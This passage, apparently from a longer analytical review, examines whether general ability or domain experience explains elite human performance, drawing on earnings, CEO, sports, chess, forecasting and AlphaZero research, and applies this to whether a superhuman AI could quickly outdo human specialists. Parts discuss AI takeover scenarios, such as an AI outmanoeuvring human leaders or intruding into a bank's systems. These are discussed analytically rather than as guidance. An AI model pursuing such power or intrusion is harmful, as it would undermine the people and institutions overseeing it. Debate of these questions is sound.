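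Roe didn't test less successful scientists, so her results can't show whether ability separates eminent scientists from ordinary ones. Universities also select students by exams, so scientists could be an able group even if science doesn't require high ability. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the academic selection argument*, addressed this objection by looking at chess, which has no entrance exam. Chess players also tend to be more able than non-players, so exams are probably not the whole reason experts tend to be intelligent.

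The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, the American study that Kell and Wai cite, measured ability in adolescence, before universities had selected any of the participants. Among its participants, the odds of earning a doctorate (the number of people who earn one for each person who doesn't) were about 2.5 times as high in the top 0.01 percent of ability as in the top 1 percent. The odds of having a patent were about 3.4 times as high.

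Researchers have also divided the top 1 percent into quarters. On a bell curve, the average member of the highest quarter is about 11 IQ points above the average member of the lowest. In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants who had taken the mathematics part of the SAT by age 13. Those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication decades later, even among people with the same highest degree.

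This comparison largely answers the objection that ability merely helps people get into graduate school. It doesn't support a threshold at 120 or anywhere else in the range the study covers. However, a single patent or publication is a low bar for a scientist.

### Top earners in Sweden

The evidence of a plateau is better for pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish registers to compare the careers of 59,000 men with their scores on the ability test for compulsory military service. According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2023), ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115, or the 84th percentile). The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

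Average ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive ability. Most of these jobs require a long university education, so the people in them may have differed little in ability to begin with.

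As with chess ratings, selecting people for success can't easily explain a plateau in their average ability, so very high pay probably depends on something other than ability. The researchers think luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is born into (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

Luck could produce both the plateau and the slight dip. Suppose pay normally follows ability, but one person in 200 joins a small company that grows enormously and ends up earning several times what they otherwise would. Most people earning €300,000 would then have had this lucky break, which could have happened to anyone. On average, they would be no more able than people earning €60,000, most of whom would have got there through ability, and they might be less able.

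The plateau may not hold elsewhere. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top, both for average earnings at each level of ability and for average ability at each level of earnings. The Swedish study also covered only men, and it measured only cognitive skills, so other abilities might still distinguish the highest earners.

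Even if the plateau is real, very able people are much more common among top earners than in the general population. If top earners' IQ scores average one standard deviation above the population mean and vary as much as everyone else's, 16 percent of top earners score above 130, compared with 2.3 percent of the population. If their scores vary a fifth less, the figure is still about 11 percent.

### Chief executives

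*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used records from the same military tests to study business leaders. The data covered more than a million Swedish men tested at age 18, some of whom later ran companies. The records included cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability, which a psychologist had rated in an interview. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three traits combined. Chief executives differed from people in other highly skilled professions mainly in noncognitive ability.

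A man can be in the top 5 percent on the combination of the three traits without being in the top 5 percent in intelligence. Suppose the traits are unrelated and count equally. If he is one standard deviation above average on each, he is in the top 16 percent on each but 3/√3 = 1.73 standard deviations above average on the combination, which puts him in the top 4 percent. The median chief executive may therefore be no more intelligent than the average top earner in the other study.

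In a 2014 working paper, Adams and colleagues compared these men's traits with their pay. Large-company chief executives were in the top 5 percent for traits but the top 0.2 percent for pay, and the traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between their pay and the population's. In a group of a million men, 50,000 are in the top 5 percent for traits. Sweden has far fewer large companies than that, so most men with the traits of a typical chief executive must do other work.

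Some of them may not want the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer suggests that many of the smartest people don't think the pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. Others may lack the right connections or be unlucky in their early jobs. Keuschnigg and his colleagues emphasise cumulative advantage, where early success makes later success easier. If two equally good managers compete for a promotion, the winner gets a larger team, more contacts and a better record for the next application, and after several promotions their careers may look very different.

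In the final version of the study, chief executives' traits had a weak but nearly linear relationship with their pay. This is evidence against a threshold among executives, at least for the three traits combined. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

These studies don't show that experience explains what intelligence doesn't. Chief executives usually have decades of experience, but so do many managers who never get the job. Cumulative advantage also makes the value of experience hard to measure. Someone promoted early gets more experience of leading people, and that experience would predict further success even if they had learned little from it.

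### World-class performers and the amount they practised

To test whether experience in a field separates the very best from the nearly best, Güllich and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous opera composers. They compared world-class adults with people just below that level.

World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes of the same age. On average, they had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. They had also started their main sport later and taken longer to reach their first national and international championships. The pattern was reversed among junior athletes, where the better ones had started earlier and specialised more.

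Results in other fields were similar. Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than winners of national awards, and had taken longer to become professors. In an analysis of 911 operas, operas were less successful when their composers had already written many of the same genre, but more successful when their composers had written many works across all genres. Scientists, artists and film directors who had a "hot streak" of several very successful works in a row had usually spent the preceding years on other subjects or styles.

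| Field | More practice in other disciplines | Slower early progress |
|---|---|---|
| Athletics | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Music | 0.39 | no estimate |
| Chess | no estimate | 0.56 |

The figures are differences, in standard deviations, between world-class performers and those just below them. A difference of 0.5 means that the average world-class performer had done more practice in other disciplines than about 69 percent of the comparison group.

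The chess result is the most striking but the least reliable. Players who had ranked in the world's top three over the past decade peaked 48 Elo points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points below them at age 14. A typical future top-three player would have been expected to score about 41 percent against a typical member of the other group at age 14, and 57 percent when both were at their peaks. But one group had only 15 players and the other nine. If ratings at age 14 had a standard deviation of 150 points, a gap of at least 62 points would occur by chance about one time in three.

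Direct evidence on practice within a performer's own field is also more limited than the overall conclusion suggests. The data included practice time for athletes and the number of earlier operas for composers. For scientists they covered other disciplines and career progress, and for chess players only ratings and the age at which they became grandmasters. The finding that the best performers practise their own discipline less therefore rests mainly on data from athletes.

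Even so, the evidence counts strongly against the claim that domain experience becomes the decisive difference at the very top. Some people accept that claim because general ability predicts little among elite performers. But among elite athletes, more practice in their own sport goes with slightly worse results, so by the same reasoning that practice would have to matter even less than general ability.

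Experience is still necessary. Many of the world-class performers had practised their own discipline a great deal, and they differed much less from their rivals than from the general public. The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* points out that even Mozart, who was composing as a small child, wrote most of the works he is remembered for in his twenties and thirties.

Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the pattern. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them. Varied practice may make them better at learning, for example by teaching them which methods work for them. Or people who don't specialise early may avoid injuries and burnout. If the second explanation is right, some of what top performers gain from experience is a general ability to learn, which they can use in more than one field. We can't choose between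 the three from the data, and as Semafor's *Late bloomers tend to outperform child prodigies, study says* (2026) notes, nobody can assign children to careers at random.

### Could selection have reversed the results?

Critics soon objected that the study's result reflected collider bias, a false association that selection can create between two causes of success. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* raised the possibility and remarked that short players do well in the NBA. The geneticist Michel Nivard, whom Punditokraterne quotes, argued that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that the negative relationship among the elite "is the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same criticism in a post that Bubbles reproduces.

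Whether they are right depends on how people got into the samples. Suppose early and adult performance correlate 0.5 in the population, and that we study the top 1 percent on a score that adds some fraction of early performance to adult performance:

| Weight of early performance (adult performance = 1) | Correlation between early and adult performance in the selected group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
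| 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −0.55 |

Selecting only on adult performance weakens the correlation but leaves it positive. If early performance also counts, even a tenth as much, the correlation disappears or turns slightly negative.

Güllich and colleagues defined their groups by adult success, which seems to put them in the first row. But early success can help people get into a sample. A physicist who became famous for early work may receive Nobel nominations without making a discovery that deserves the prize, while someone with an unremarkable early career is nominated only after a major discovery. The nominees who never won would then have better early records than the winners, as the review found, even if early success did not hurt a scientist's chances of winning.

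The correlation reverses only if early success makes up for weaker adult performance in this way. If a youth academy dismissed everyone below a fixed level of early performance, the correlation would stay positive under the same bell-curve assumptions. Collider bias is therefore a plausible explanation for the Nobel result, but a less plausible one for the chess result, because the researchers chose the players by their adult ratings. For athletes, its plausibility depends on whether former junior stars with mediocre adult results are more likely than others with similar results to stay in competition, and therefore in the researchers' data.

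The review argues that range restriction and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones, could not explain why the relationships become negative. This is a good argument against those two statistical artefacts, because both weaken a relationship without reversing it. But collider bias can reverse a relationship, so the argument doesn't answer Nivard's objection.

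*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, the preprint on selection mentioned earlier, found that results depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. It adds that selection can make weakly helpful and weakly harmful factors look the same, so the small negative effects of specialised practice could actually be small positive ones.

If the critics are right, we can't conclude that world-class athletes benefited from practising their sport less. For the same reason, we can't conclude from a low correlation between intelligence and performance among experts that intelligence stopped helping them. Anyone who argues that experience matters most at the elite level needs a reason to accept the elite data on ability but not on practice.

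### Why most champions were not child stars

Güllich and colleagues also report that top performers in youth and in adulthood are mostly different people. Of the juniors who competed internationally, 82 percent never did so as adults, and 72 percent of the adults who competed internationally had not done so as juniors. Dimakis objects that this ignores base rates, since young people who are not stars far outnumber those who are.

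Suppose 100 of 10,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors, and 18 of those 100 do so again as adults. The review gives an odds ratio of 49 between such juniors and everyone else, which implies that about 0.44 percent of the others, or 44 of the remaining 9,900, also compete internationally as adults. That makes 62 adult internationals, of whom 71 percent were not junior internationals, almost exactly the reported figure. Yet a junior international was about 41 times as likely as another athlete to reach that level, which is close to Dimakis's figure of 40.

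The review acknowledges this advantage. Its finding is still useful to a sports federation, because a programme that admits only junior stars will miss most future champions, but the finding doesn't show that early performance is a poor predictor.

The most extreme claim concerns money. According to the review, the top 1 percent in childhood cognitive ability and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties are 99 percent different people. The researchers calculated the overlap as

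$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{people in both groups}}{\text{people in at least one of the groups}}$$

Among 10,000 people, the first group has 100 members and the second has 500. Even if all 100 gifted children became top earners, the overlap would be only 100/500 = 20 percent, and the groups would still be "80 percent different people". The overlap stays low at any realistic correlation between ability and earnings:

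| Correlation between ability and earnings | Gifted children who become top earners | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 19 of 100 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 36 of 100 | 6% |
| Every gifted child succeeds | 100 of 100 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 would be impressive, but it would still allow the headline that 94 percent of the people were different.

The reported overlap of 1 percent is low even by this standard. Allowing for rounding, it means that 3 to 9 of the 100 gifted children became top earners, when chance alone would produce 5. This conflicts with the strong overall relationship between ability and wages in Sweden, and with a 2023 finding, cited by Semafor, that gifted young people tend to earn more than average. The review combined two sources for this estimate: one followed 2,329 gifted adolescents, and the other looked back at the childhood scores of top earners among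 3.9 million people. If the two sources measured ability or income differently, the estimate could be too low. Many of the most able people also spend their twenties earning doctorates, so their mid-thirties may be too early to judge their pay.

The review's figure is much higher for graduates of elite British schools, who make up about 1 percent of the population. Their overlap with the top 5 percent of earners at age 42 was 8 percent, which implies that about 44 in 100 became top earners. The comparison with gifted children is loose, because the ages and populations differ and elite schools also select for ability. But the higher figure fits the Swedish researchers' view that social background matters a lot for who reaches the highest incomes.

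## The argument from human experts to superhuman AI

Writers who doubt that a superhuman AI could quickly outdo human specialists often appeal to what we know about human experts. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Among the best people in a field, differences in general ability add little to performance.
2. Differences in domain experience do most of the work.
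3. An AI's general capability plays the part that general ability plays in people.
4. Therefore, a superhuman general AI would still need experience in each field before it could outperform the best specialists.

The conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, so it is worth asking at each step whether a better premise would support the same conclusion.

### Does ability add little among the best?

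Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about leadership. They observe that chief executives and political leaders are seldom the cleverest people in their societies. They argue that this is because small uncertainties add up as a plan reaches further into the future, so extra reasoning power helps less with long-term strategy than with tasks that have quick results, such as programming. They doubt that an AI could outmanoeuvre human leaders who have AI tools of their own.

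Sotala describes the same limit using weather forecasts. Forecasters can measure the atmosphere at only a limited number of points, and any error in the starting figures grows as the forecast extends. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. If each extra day required twice as many, an organisation with a thousand times as many measurements as its rival could forecast only about ten days further ahead.

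This argument about unpredictability applies to experience as much as to intelligence. If nobody can foresee an event by reasoning, decades in office won't help either. How predictable a field is also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala suggests that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and cites a 2015 study in which a program judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did.

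The typical leader's IQ is weak evidence of how much more a cleverer leader would achieve, because ambition, connections and luck also decide who gets the job. Low correlations among experts are also weak evidence, because experts have already been selected for skill.

Some evidence from the top of the range points the other way. Sotala cites another result from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Of participants in the top quarter of the top 1 percent in ability, 3 percent later had tenure at one of the 50 best US universities, compared with 0.4 percent of those in the bottom quarter. The lower figure is probably based on only a few people, so the ratio is imprecise, but tenure at such a university is much harder to achieve than a single patent or publication.

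### Does experience do most of the work?

The human evidence doesn't support this premise as it stands. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less than national-class athletes of the same age, and experience predicted job performance less well among veterans than among newer workers. Selection may distort these findings, but no more than it distorts the low correlations for ability.

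A better premise is that nobody reaches the top without a lot of experience. In the Argentine chess survey, for example, no one became a master with less than 3,000 hours of practice. This premise doesn't depend on any correlation among experts. But whether it applies to AI depends on why people need the experience.

Human experts need domain experience partly to build patterns, as chess players do, and partly to learn particular facts. A factory's purchasing manager knows which supplier delivers late and which foreman exaggerates. Nobody could deduce these things from physics or economics. Much of this knowledge exists only in private records or in people's heads, and some of it is tacit, meaning that practitioners haven't written it down and often can't. Critics of takeover scenarios stress that even a brilliant newcomer would have to ask, watch or try things out to get it. A stranger who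 asked a company's staff many odd questions would also arouse suspicion.

This seems the most convincing part of the case, because it applies to any degree of intelligence. No system can know a fact that its evidence leaves open, although a more intelligent one may need less evidence to settle the matter. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemical samples is contaminated, and that a chemist can test any mixture of them. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer method is to test a mixture of half the samples, work out which half contains the contaminated one, and repeat the procedure with that half. This takes ten tests, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish between

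$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possibilities. Nine results can distinguish between only 512, so not even an infinitely intelligent chemist could be sure of finding the sample in nine tests. Intelligence reduces the necessary experience by a factor of 50 here, and then it stops helping.

### Is an AI's capability like human ability?

Psychologists use tests of fluid reasoning to study ability separately from learned knowledge. AI developers build the two together, because the training that makes a language model better at reasoning also gives it a great deal of recorded knowledge about medicine, law and programming. A system with high general capability would therefore enter most fields knowing more than a bright beginner does.

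Some definitions of intelligence also make it hard to treat ability and experience as competing explanations of expertise. Sotala uses the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He interprets this as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the greatest reward. By this definition, a more intelligent system needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. It may still need some, but we can't assume it needs as much as a human does.

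People also specialise in a way that AI systems may not have to. A surgeon can't learn law while she is operating, so hardly anyone is among the best in several unrelated fields. Some critics expect a similar pattern in AI, with specialised systems beating general ones at each task. They also predict that a general system will keep odd weaknesses in areas where its developers had no reason to correct them, so it could be superb at programming but naive about diplomacy.

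They may be right about which AI will be best at each task, but a general system could outperform people without beating every specialised AI. It also wouldn't have to divide a single working life between fields. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that modestly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically useful tasks, points out that a team of AIs could copy the memories of whichever member had the relevant expertise, which a team of people can't do.

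### A different conclusion from the same research

Sotala bases his account of expertise on Klein, Ericsson, Shanteau and Kahneman, whose work gives experience a central role. Yet he concludes that we can't rule out an AI developing great real-world capabilities in a relatively short time. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and simulation. Pattern recognition is knowing at once what a situation means and what to do about it. Simulation is using those patterns to work out how a situation arose or what an action would lead to. He then asks how far and how quickly an AI could surpass people at each.

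Human simulations are small, usually involving about three causes and six steps, according to Klein. In one of his cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would develop after socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange rates. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of these factors and mostly followed their political leanings. The professor mistakenly expected the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised.

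Sotala argues that an AI could handle many more factors at once than a human can, and could add a factor, such as the government's caution, after seeing where its forecast had gone wrong. He acknowledges that human working memory isn't like computer memory, so better simulations might require new algorithms as well as more hardware.

His main evidence that general reasoning can replace experience in a field comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch by a certain date. The most accurate, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects. One of them, Bill Flack, had to judge whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first found out whether polonium would still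 be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including someone planting it after Arafat's death, and looked into each one.

The project used the Brier score, which measures squared error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. At the end of the second, the superforecasters scored 0.07. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score about 0.25 by always giving the actual outcome a 65 percent chance, and about 0.07 by always giving it 81 percent. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. A newspaper columnist reported that the superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30 percent, but his source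 was an unnamed participant, and the agencies never confirmed the claim.

So people can sometimes make up for a lack of experience in a field with careful reasoning and research. But Flack could look up what specialists in polonium testing had already learned, and the superforecasters had a year of practice at forecasting itself before they reached 0.07. The events they forecast were also fairly near, and Tetlock found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

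Sotala first considers how people differ in the speed at which they learn patterns. In one study of children learning musical instruments, some made far fewer errors the second time they played a piece, apparently because they remembered their earlier mistakes. Slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or forgot them. Children who already played another instrument also learned faster, perhaps because they could read music automatically and had attention to spare.

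Sotala infers that an AI with a larger working memory and better error detection might learn from fewer examples than any human. It could also study each example more thoroughly. Chess students improve by comparing their moves with a grandmaster's and working out what they missed, but they can do this only for limited periods. An AI with enough computing power could do it with everything it observed. This was conjecture in 2017, when Sotala wrote, and the deep learning systems of the time relied on vast datasets.

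He is more persuasive about why Ericsson's findings may not carry over. Ericsson restricted deliberate practice to fields with objective measures of performance, highly developed expertise and active competition, which excludes business management, teaching and engineering. The remaining fields, such as chess, are the ones AI can most easily master without general intelligence. Even if general intelligence eventually stops mattering in those fields, we can't infer that it stops mattering in running a company or planning a war.

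### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Suppose researchers had perfect data on people, and found that each additional standard deviation of ability raised performance by 0.3 standard deviations between IQs of 100 and 150. They still wouldn't know what much greater ability would achieve. Consider two curves, where x is ability in standard deviations above the human average:

$$\text{linear: } \text{performance} = 0.3x \qquad\qquad \text{saturating: } \text{performance} = 3\tanh(0.1x)$$

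The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises in almost a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1, so the second curve never goes above 3.

| Ability | Linear curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 (x = 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IQ 115 (x = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| IQ 130 (x = 2) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| IQ 150 (x = 3.33) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| x = 10 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| x = 20 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| x = 50 | 15.0 | 3.0 |

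At an IQ of 150, the curves differ by 0.04 standard deviations. Performance varies much more among people with the same IQ, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. Researchers would have to test about 2,900 people with an IQ of 150 before the gap between the curves reached two standard errors, and only about one person in 2,300 scores that high. Yet at x = 50, the linear curve predicts five times as much performance as the saturating one.

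A curve that bends upwards could fit the human data just as well. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect one in complex projects. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Each further level of planning multiplies the delay again, so greater ability should matter most in large, difficult and novel projects, where people can't rely on experience. But the essay also raises the opposite possibility, that the number of options to consider grows so fast in complex problems that people are already close to the useful limit of intelligence.

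Values of x beyond the human range don't even have a clear meaning. Psychologists construct the IQ scale by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve, on which about one person in a billion would exceed 190. Nobody can say what an IQ of 850 (x = 50) would be, or where an AI belongs on the scale.

Returns to intelligence probably diminish at some point, but Sotala sees no obvious reason why this should happen exactly at the human level. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, but these limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be.

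Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who have both argued that AI might overtake humanity quickly, compare species instead of people. The difference between a dull person and Einstein, which seems huge to us, is small compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. Bostrom notes that other animals can't acquire human cognitive abilities even when humans train them intensively. In a sample that included both people and chimpanzees, general ability would predict skill at chemistry very well, and no amount of experience would let a chimpanzee catch up. Yudkowsky adds that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so enormous gains in ability don't always require equally large increases in hardware.

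The comparison with chimpanzees undermines any inference from small differences in ability among people to the effects of a very large difference. It is weaker evidence that ability can replace experience. Practice can't make up for a chimpanzee's lower ability, but that doesn't mean a superhuman AI's greater ability could make up for a lack of practice. Large brains alone didn't give humans their power. People lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' history, and they developed science and industry by building on knowledge passed down by earlier generations.

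The argument also involves extrapolating to very low levels of experience, since every human expert has plenty. We can see how much this matters by putting numbers into the earlier equation for performance, with experience in place of knowledge:

$$\text{performance} = 0.3 \times \text{ability} + 0.5 \times \text{experience} + c \times (\text{ability} \times \text{experience})$$

Suppose a system's ability is ten standard deviations above the human average, and having no experience counts as five standard deviations below average. If c is zero, the system's performance is 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, somewhat better than the average practitioner's. If c is +0.05, meaning that more able people gain more from practice (as the long-term chess ratings suggest), performance falls to −2.0, worse than about 98 percent of practitioners. If c is −0.05, performance is 3.0, better than about 99.9 percent of them.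 Researchers would need roughly 2,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of this size, and most studies of experts have fewer than 100. Human data therefore can't show whether such a system, without experience, would perform far worse or far better than most practitioners.

### Needing experience and being held back by it

A superhuman AI might need experience in every field. This need would hold it back only if the experience were slow or expensive to get.

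The chemist's problem shows the difference. She can find the contaminated sample even faster by running all ten tests at once. She numbers the samples from 0 to 999 in ten-digit binary. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results, read as binary digits, give the contaminated sample's number.

| Method | Tests | Time if a test takes one minute | Time if a test takes two years |
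|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at a time | about 500 | about 8 hours | about 1,000 years |
| Halving the group each time | 10 | 10 minutes | 20 years |
| Ten mixtures at once | 10 | 1 minute | 2 years |

She needs the tests whichever method she uses. This hardly matters if each test takes a minute, but if each takes two years, as a medical trial might, even the best method can't give her an answer sooner.

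Bill Hibbard's argument that an AI would have to learn slowly, because interaction takes time, therefore depends on his assumption about how much slow interaction it would need. Sotala replies that an AI can get a lot of feedback from existing records. A chess player can predict the next move in a published game and then look it up, and an AI could check its predictions about social behaviour against the huge record of human interaction online. He expects an AI could learn software security and mathematics largely without outside contact, but that physics would probably require new experiments.

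He adds that an AI could start with the fields it can learn fastest, and that these alone might give it enough capability. If so, an AI could become powerful without mastering every field, and a field that is slow to learn would protect people only if the AI needed it. It is hard to judge in advance which fields an AI would need, because success in a field it learns quickly often depends on something that is slow to learn. For example, a system that quickly finds flaws in a bank's software may still not know how the bank's staff will react when they notice an intruder.

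AI research itself combines fast and slow work. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that training a cutting-edge model takes a lot of time and expensive hardware, however clever the researchers are. Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent on thinking and programming and four spent waiting for experiments. If an AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take four months, making it only 2.5 times as fast. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only a quarter of them, the project would take one month, making it ten times as fast. The essay considers that a superintelligent AI might be anywhere from three to a thousand times as productive as human researchers, depending on how often people miss breakthroughs they could have made with existing data.

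The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, expect the main delays to come from organisations. Much of the knowledge in a company or hospital is tacit, so developers can't obtain it just by collecting more text. They have to use AI systems in each sector and learn from the results, which people are slow to allow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could greatly surpass trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suspect that the unpredictability of events limits forecasters more than a lack of intelligence does.

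The argument depends on organisations controlling access to the experience an AI needs. It would be much weaker if a developer could learn from thousands of workplaces at once, or if an AI could practise outside them. The problems with the human data don't weaken it, because it doesn't depend on how well IQ predicts performance among experts.

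## How an AI can gain domain experience

An AI can learn something about medicine or business from what practitioners have written, without working in a hospital or a company. In some fields it can also practise in a simulation. When it learns on the job, its developer may be able to pass the lessons on to thousands of copies. These methods suit different kinds of knowledge, and some are far slower than others.

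### Learning from written records

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Knowing some medicine helps it predict how a case report continues, so this training teaches it the facts, procedures and typical reasoning of many fields. It gains this experience second-hand, from the writing of more practitioners than anyone could read in a lifetime.

A model can become more reliable than the people it learns from. Suppose eleven doctors each choose between two diagnoses, each doctor is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right 92 percent of the time. But real doctors share many mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks, and a majority can't correct an error that everyone makes.

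Silver and Sutton, two computer scientists known for their work on learning by trial and error, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an AI can achieve only so much by imitating people. They suggest that an AI trained only on texts written 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms. People corrected such ideas by doing experiments, and an AI would have to do the same to correct today's mistakes. Silver and Sutton also expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model.

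Records also omit tacit knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models could help beginners learn laboratory skills. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without a teacher. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

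Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with internet access alone (6.6 percent). The AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so their test scores poorly predicted how much they would help a beginner in the lab.

The trial could easily have missed a useful effect, however, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, which just missed statistical significance even on a one-sided test for a benefit (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

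Some of the results suggest that text conveys hands-on skill poorly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But the models also made mistakes about information that people do write down, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. And more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that biologists traditionally pick up from a mentor, so some knowledge that seems tacit can evidently be learned from videos and practice.

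In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The relationship was about as strong in the group with AI, but it was not statistically significant. General ability therefore seems to have helped beginners learn even a skill that depends heavily on practice.

We can't infer much about a superhuman AI from this trial, because the models date from mid-2025 and people did the lab work. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. An AI that controlled the equipment itself wouldn't have these problems, but it would have to see and handle the cells as well as a person does.

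### Practising in a simulation

A program that can practise can learn more than people have recorded. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its best-known predecessor, AlphaGo, started with databases of human games (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

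AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are random guesses. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that look good or that it has seldom tried. This search produces better move probabilities than the network did. The program plays against itself until the game ends, and the rules determine the result. It then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those from the search and its estimates are closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search, and because the program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate.

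| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an existing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (an early AlphaGo) |

AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program that experts had refined, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. Similarly, the chess masters De Groot studied found better moves than weaker players without searching further. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

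These results came from getting a lot of experience quickly, and don't show that AlphaZero learned much from each game. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, about 240 times as many, in nine hours, because 5,000 specialised chips were playing nearly 1,400 games a second.

Learning through simulated practice requires exact rules and a fast way to score the results. AlphaZero used the rules of chess to work out which position each move would lead to, when a game was over and who had won. If a person had needed one minute to score each game, scoring all 44 million would have taken 84 years of nonstop work. If the programmed rules had been wrong, AlphaZero would have learned a game other than chess. An AI that practised negotiating with simulated customers would learn how those customers behave, which helps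 with real ones only if the simulation is accurate.

A few fields outside games meet these requirements. In formal mathematics, for example, a program can check every step of a proof. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs and generated another hundred million by practising with such a checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that the approach didn't carry over to open-ended real-world problems.

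### Specialised and general models

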